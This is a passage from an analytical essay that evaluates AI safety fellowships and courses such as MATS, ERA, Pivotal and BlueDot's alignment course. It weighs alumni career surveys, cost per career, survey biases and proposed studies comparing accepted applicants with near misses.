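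Edwards also noted the best counterargument, that authors on these forums often revise their posts after reading the comments, much as academics revise a paper after peer review. They do, and some commenters know the subject better than the author. Few journals provide criticism as quickly or openly as these forums. When ERA announced that it would accept only AI projects, two of its former research managers publicly criticized its reasons in detail in the same discussion.

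But comments are a less reliable check than peer review. A journal editor chooses reviewers who know the subject and can refuse to publish until the author has answered them. On a forum, nobody has to comment, and the author can ignore anyone who does. Forum readers also tend to share many assumptions, so they may all miss the same mistake. Outside experts, such as specialists in nuclear strategy, may not know the EA Forum exists and so won't correct a fellow's post about deterrence.

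Mentors partly make up for this. Specialists advised Pálya and Delaney, and O'Brien had senior co-authors. Edwards's complaint applies most to fellows who write alone and get an hour or less of mentoring a week.

Lack of time is another reason for the shortage of papers. Eight to ten weeks is rarely enough to learn a subject, choose a question, answer it and write a paper, and peer review usually takes months more, after the stipend has ended. Weiler spent nearly a third of her fellowship on an approach she abandoned, which is fairly normal for research. Requiring a journal article would have pushed fellows towards safe topics or towards joining someone else's project, as CSER's summer interns did.

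This explains why fellows had no paper in September, but not why many projects had no published result a year or two later. A programme that wanted more research could pay its most promising fellows to finish, much as ERA now does with its longer funded positions. It could also ask an outside specialist to read each final report, which would cost much less than another fellow. Forum comments are probably enough review for an introduction to a field, such as Weiler's. Advice to governments on nuclear weapons or dangerous viruses needs a more careful check, because people might act on it.

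## Where participants went to work, and how much the programmes caused

Most former fellows whose careers have been traced now work in AI safety. The usual figure for MATS and similar fellowships is about 80%. More than a third of the people accepted onto the Cambridge alignment course in 2022 were working in the field two years later. It is much less clear how many would have entered the field without the programmes. The alignment course offers some of the best evidence on this, because its organisers knew what participants had planned to do before taking it.

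### The alignment course, two years later

BlueDot Impact's team ran the course and accepted 342 people in early 2022. The team judged from their CVs and application forms that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. In January 2024 it sent them a survey, and it also searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs. It found 123 people (36%) working on AI safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

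BlueDot claims to have caused only some of the 105 careers. When they applied, 85 of these people already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot believes that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, though its conclusion counts all 20. It claims only that the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

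The study was fairly careful by the standards of the field. Searching public profiles picks up people who ignore surveys, and the application forms recorded participants' plans before anyone had a reason to exaggerate how much the course had changed them. But people who plan one career at 22 often end up in another. ChatGPT's release between the two counts might also have led some of the 20 to become interested in AI safety. Attendance records were poor, so some of the 123 may have done little of the course.

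The true number could also be higher than 20, because some of the 85 might have dropped their tentative plans if they hadn't taken the course.

BlueDot could have learned more by running the same search of public profiles on the 108 applicants it turned down, to see how many entered the field without the course. They were probably weaker candidates on average, so the comparison would have overstated the course's effect. But if a quarter of them had also been working in AI safety by 2024, the 36% would look much less impressive.

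### What each career cost

BlueDot put the course's cost at roughly £440 per student, so 342 places cost about £150,000. The cost per career depends almost entirely on how many careers the course caused.

| Careers caused by the course | Cost per career |
|---|---|
| 105, everyone who entered the field | £1,400 |
| 20, everyone who entered without having planned to | £7,500 |
| 10, half of those | £15,000 |

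The highest of these figures is more than ten times the lowest, though every row describes the same course and budget. Even so, £15,000 is a low price for a career that may last decades. The course was cheap enough that it would probably have been worth running even if it had caused only a handful of people to take up such careers, provided they were good at the work.

An outside assessment of a similar programme gives some support to BlueDot's estimate. AI Safety Camp puts beginners into small research teams, mostly online, for a few weeks. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, looked up 101 people who had attended three of the camps and found that 21 had since published their first work on AI, not counting camp projects. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, they counted only eight who had plausibly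 changed direction.

Holton and Yagudin concluded that 5 to 10% of the camp's participants became AI safety researchers who otherwise would not have, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. BlueDot's 20 people are 6% of its 342 places. The two results are close, but both depend on someone's judgement of what another person would have done without the programme. The camp's organisers commissioned Holton and Yagudin's assessment, and the directors of the firm that carried it out had attended the camp. Holton, who led the work, had expected hardly any real changes of direction and was surprised to find several clear ones.

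The summer fellowships cost far more per person, so it matters more what they caused. CERI's 2022 grant came to about $21,000 for each fellow. Suppose a programme spends that much on each of 100 people, and 80 of them end up in the field. That is about $26,000 for each person in the field. If 40 of the 80 would have got there anyway, each additional career cost about $52,000, and if 70 would have, it cost $210,000. The fellows also did some research, which would offset part of this cost, but a fellowship is an expensive way to recruit if most of the people it admits are already committed.

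### MATS alumni

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the pilot in winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control (keeping an AI system safe even if it has the wrong aims), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS's headline figure of 78% combines these two groups.

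About 46% of the roughly 157 alumni responded to the survey, and around 56 of those who responded worked on alignment. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news are usually more willing to fill in a survey about their careers, so the true share was probably below the 78% found among respondents.

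The 29% figure for independent research is also hard to interpret, because some of these people had chosen to work alone on an idea they cared about, while others were living on short grants until they could find a job. One respondent had been applying for suitable AI safety positions for years and had started to doubt that they could make much difference. Another had found the experience slightly negative overall because it left them feeling they did not belong in the field.

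MATS followed up a later group more closely. In 2024, 36 scholars stayed for a four-month extension after the main programme, and 18 of them answered questions roughly five months after it ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety and four were doing some safety-related work. Three had no job, which MATS called a partial failure to prepare them. Only one of the 18 was working at a technical safety organisation, while six were doing independent research and four were studying for a PhD. Most of the scholars had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded.

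MATS had selected these people twice, once for the main programme and again for the extension. Their experience suggests that a high share of participants "working in AI safety" can include many in insecure positions, though 18 people is a small group and five months is a short time to find a job.

MATS's more recent figures are higher. In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. In another notice, it applied both figures only to people who graduated before 2025, which is sensible because recent graduates may still be on extensions or looking for work. MATS did not explain in either notice how it had counted.

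In the third quarter of 2025, 123 former fellows answered a survey. In each cohort, at least half of those who replied worked for an AI safety organisation, and in some cohorts more than four-fifths did. MATS warned that successful and engaged alumni were the most likely to respond, so it recommended treating the results as an upper limit on what the programme had achieved.

### ERA, Pivotal and the largest dataset

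The broadest study, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, covers nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal. Clay reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows and found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them for non-profits. Clay also estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

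Clay called the 80% figure directional rather than conclusive. He had produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted. When readers were surprised by how high it was, he replied that he had not used a formal definition. The sample probably also raised the figure, because it includes only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left AI safety for other work have less reason to list it.

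The data on moves between fellowships are more reliable, because they required less judgement. Of the 84 ERA fellows whom Clay found, 17 (20%) went on to another fellowship, while only eight had done one before. At Pivotal, 15% did another fellowship afterwards and 12% had done one before; at MATS, the figures were 7% and 15%. ERA therefore seems to serve partly as preparation for other programmes, particularly the one at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Clay counted 13 people who had moved between the two, in either direction.

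Fellows could be doing a second fellowship because they are progressing or because jobs are scarce. Clay thought it did not seem "enormously efficient" for more than 10% of all fellows to do another one. A commenter disagreed, saying that some people need three months to change careers and others need six. The data fit both views. If several programmes train the same person, they should not all count that person as a full success.

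ERA's own record is much less informative about how many fellows stay in the field. ERA has supported more than 200 fellows and names 27 alumni who are working to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Four are listed at GovAI and three at the UK AI Security Institute. Others work at think tanks, research charities and universities. One, Catherine Brewer, works at Coefficient Giving, ERA's main known funder. Oscar Delaney, who studied the screening of DNA orders at CERI in 2022, is now at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

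The list shows that some fellows reached influential jobs, but not what share did, because ERA chose these 27 people for the work they now do. Dividing 27 by 200 gives 13%, but this should not be read as the share who stayed in the field, since ERA does not present the list as complete. The list is also slightly out of date, as it places Claire Dennis at GovAI, while ERA's profile of her on the same page describes her as working on AI governance at Microsoft.

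Pivotal had 129 alumni from seven cohorts by spring 2026. It names three organisations that former fellows founded and several employers of its alumni, including Google DeepMind, GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute, but does not say how many alumni work in AI safety. Pivotal reports high satisfaction ratings, but says they would be easy to game and are not the same as research impact.

### Who counts as working in AI safety

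The studies don't all use the same criteria. BlueDot counted roughly full-time work motivated by AI safety, MATS let alumni classify themselves, and Clay decided case by case. A doctoral student who spends half the week on alignment might be counted in one study but not in another.

Jobs at AI companies are the hardest to classify. Three of the alumni in the MATS survey described their work as AI "capabilities", which means making systems more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, though one also worked on alignment. According to MATS, the third described working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator run by the investor Entrepreneur First. But ERA lists one of its former fellows, who is at the same incubator, among those reducing the risks of AI.

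People who worry about AI also disagree about whether working at a leading AI company helps. Someone who believes these companies create most of the danger might count a job on a pretraining team as harmful, even if the person took it to make the model safer. One reader told Clay that the most important question he had left unanswered was what share of fellows worked at each company, and how many of them worked on capabilities. His 4.5% figure covers only people outside safety teams, and a fuller breakdown would let readers decide for themselves which jobs to count as harmful.

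### Why a high share proves little

The fellows surveyed in summer 2022 put their chance of a career in existential risk at about 80% before their programmes had really begun. That question covered more than AI safety, so the figure is not quite comparable with Clay's 80%, but the similarity shows that a programme could easily get such a result just by selecting people who were already committed.

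In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without the stipend, which had recently been $4,800 a month. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway.

This argument is good but incomplete. Someone willing to work unpaid may still need a mentor, and might have spent a year making little progress without one. In a survey that allowed more than one answer, 24% of MATS's winter 2023–24 scholars said they might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. The programme may have changed the direction of the second group's careers, at least for a while.

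Alumni surveys can ask people directly whether a programme made the difference, but the answers are hard to trust. In the MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that one of their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers makes the figure much less useful, because it doesn't show how many people chose "probably". People also tend to credit whatever they remember best, and few would tell an organisation that paid and housed them that it had made no difference.

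Two programmes may each have good reason to believe they were essential to the same success. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's organisers also list two of Apollo's founders among their alumni, and some camp participants described Apollo as a project with people they had met there. Both programmes could have been essential, because a person may need several pieces of help in a row. But a funder who added up the successes each programme reported would count Apollo twice.

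Even if a programme got someone a job, the field may not have gained a researcher. Thomas-Walters points out that the employer might otherwise have hired somebody equally good. Some scholars left the MATS extension without jobs, which suggests that this is a real problem, and MATS itself noted that there were more interested researchers than positions.

Alumni's accounts of what they gained suggest the same thing. When asked in the 2025 survey how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make people more useful wherever they work, while a stronger CV mainly helps them beat other applicants, though it also saves employers some effort in finding good people.

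For the alignment course, this could halve the estimate again. Suppose the course brought 20 people into the field, but ten of them took jobs that equally able people would otherwise have filled. The course then caused 20 career changes but added ten workers to the field, at a cost of about £15,000 per added worker. Someone who founds an organisation or brings in new money has the opposite effect, because they create new jobs.

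The obvious way to deal with most of these problems is to follow a similar group who did not take part. Thomas-Walters examined what 17 AI safety training programmes had published, including MATS, ERA and BlueDot, and found that none had reported on such a comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. After she published her findings, another organisation, ML4Good, released an impact assessment that it had previously shown only to a funder, and said it would aim to include a comparison group next time.

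Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations into MATS's impact but never published them. If so, Coefficient Giving, the main funder, may know considerably more about that impact than applicants, mentors and smaller donors, who have to rely on the 80% figure.

### Speeding people up

Kidd also thought the criticism was based on a misunderstanding of what MATS was for. Its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if some would have got there without it. BlueDot makes a similar claim about the 85 people on its course who already had plans.

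In an earlier discussion, Kidd argued that without a programme like MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with other researchers and hope to find a mentor. Some would succeed, he said, but more slowly. He thought this was a fairer comparison than assuming that rejected applicants carry on towards the same job.

Bringing people into the field sooner has some value, but how much depends on how long their work will matter. Suppose the alignment course brought in 85 people six months earlier than otherwise, adding about 43 years of work. If it also caused 20 careers of ten years each, those would add 200 years, so changing people's careers would matter far more than speeding them up. But Kidd expects AGI within a few years. If only the next three years count, the 20 careers add 60 years of work, which is much closer to the 43 gained through speed.

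Organisers who expect AGI soon therefore have a consistent reason to prefer committed applicants. Those who expect it to take decades should care much more about newcomers, like those at Chicago in 2022. Either way, a high share of alumni in the field does not show that the programme sped anyone up. Showing that would also require comparing how long people took to find their first job.

There is limited evidence on how much the programmes sped up participants' work. In the 2024 survey, 10% of MATS alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. These answers are about papers and posts, not jobs, and depend on respondents' guesses about when they would have finished otherwise.

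### A study of near misses

The programmes already have most of what they need for a better study. They score applicants and turn many away, and those just below the cutoff are probably much like those just above it. Thomas-Walters proposes using scores from past rounds to compare the two groups. The outcome could be whether someone is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, which a researcher can usually find out from public profiles. The researcher should fix the definition in advance and, ideally, classify each person without knowing whether they were admitted.

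The study would have to survey people twice to distinguish careers the programme changed from careers it only sped up. Suppose that after 18 months 75% of the admitted group and 60% of the near misses are working in AI safety. If the near misses have caught up four years later, the programme mainly sped people up. If the gap is still 15 percentage points, the programme caused about 15 AI safety careers for every 100 people admitted near the cutoff.

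One programme, Future Academy, has made a rough comparison between its fellows and rejected applicants. Impact Academy ran the six-month course on effective altruism and the long-term future in 2022 and 2023, mostly for newcomers. For the *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, the organisers surveyed the 30 strongest applicants they had rejected, leaving out those already heavily involved in effective altruism. They offered a $20 gift card, and 14 people replied. Of the fellows, 92% said they had changed their career plans in a way that would do more good, compared with 71% of the rejected applicants who replied.

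The second figure suggests that ambitious young people interested in such a course would go through most of these changes anyway. The remaining gap of 21 points is encouraging, but with 14 people in the comparison group it amounts to about three answers. The rejected applicants who replied were probably keener than the rest, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. But the fellows had more reason to please the organisers, which could make it look more effective.

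Impact Academy also scored the likely career contribution of each fellow and rejected applicant, and the rejected applicants' total was about 40% lower. The totals appear to cover 25 fellows, including people who dropped out, but only 21 people in the scaled-up comparison group, which would make the gap per person closer to 30%. The organisers did the scoring and knew who had taken part, so the result is weaker evidence than the answers to the simple survey question.

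A convincing study would need many more people, about 150 on each side of the line, to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 60%. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put another 63 people on a waiting list (MATS, 2026), but only some of them were close to the line. ERA and Pivotal have a few dozen fellows in a round, so they would have to combine several years of applications or pool their data with other programmes.

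The comparison is fair only if the line between acceptance and rejection is somewhat arbitrary, and some evidence suggests that it is. Depending on the cohort, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in how MATS mentors later rated fellows. Selectors therefore could not see much of what makes a good fellow. However, this evidence comes only from people who were accepted, so it does not show how well applicants who were narrowly rejected would have done.

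Comparing participants with rejected applicants also makes a programme look less effective than it is, because those rejected may get in later or join a similar programme. About 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, and someone ERA rejects may spend the same summer at Pivotal. If a fifth of the near misses later took part in something equally good, a gap of 15 points would imply a true effect of about 19 (15 divided by 0.8).

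Rejection may also put people off, and a study of near misses would count that discouragement as part of the programme's benefit, which biases the result in the other direction. The organisers of a student fellowship at Yale knew of only about three rejected applicants who ever became involved in their group, and all three had reapplied and got in, according to a comment on *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*. Comparing near misses with people who started an application but never finished it might give some idea of how large this effect is, though those people were probably less interested to begin with.

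Someone who selects applicants for ML4Good raised a deeper objection to the design. A programme might admit 15 people mainly for the sake of the best three, who could achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth does not measure the programme's effect on those three. When a different commenter made a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make its biggest difference near the admissions cutoff. That seems right about who enters the field, but it is less convincing for founders, since a very able person might have worked in AI safety anyway but started an organisation only because of someone they met on the programme.

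A lottery among good applicants would avoid some of these problems, and another commenter suggested that MATS try one. Kidd was reluctant, saying that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and that giving them weaker ones would waste scarce mentoring time. He also thought 6 to 18 months was a long time to wait for results when AGI might be only a few years away. Thomas-Walters pointed out that neither objection applies to a study of past rounds. MATS took its first scholars in 2021, so the people it narrowly rejected in its early rounds have had years to find work in AI safety or give up looking.
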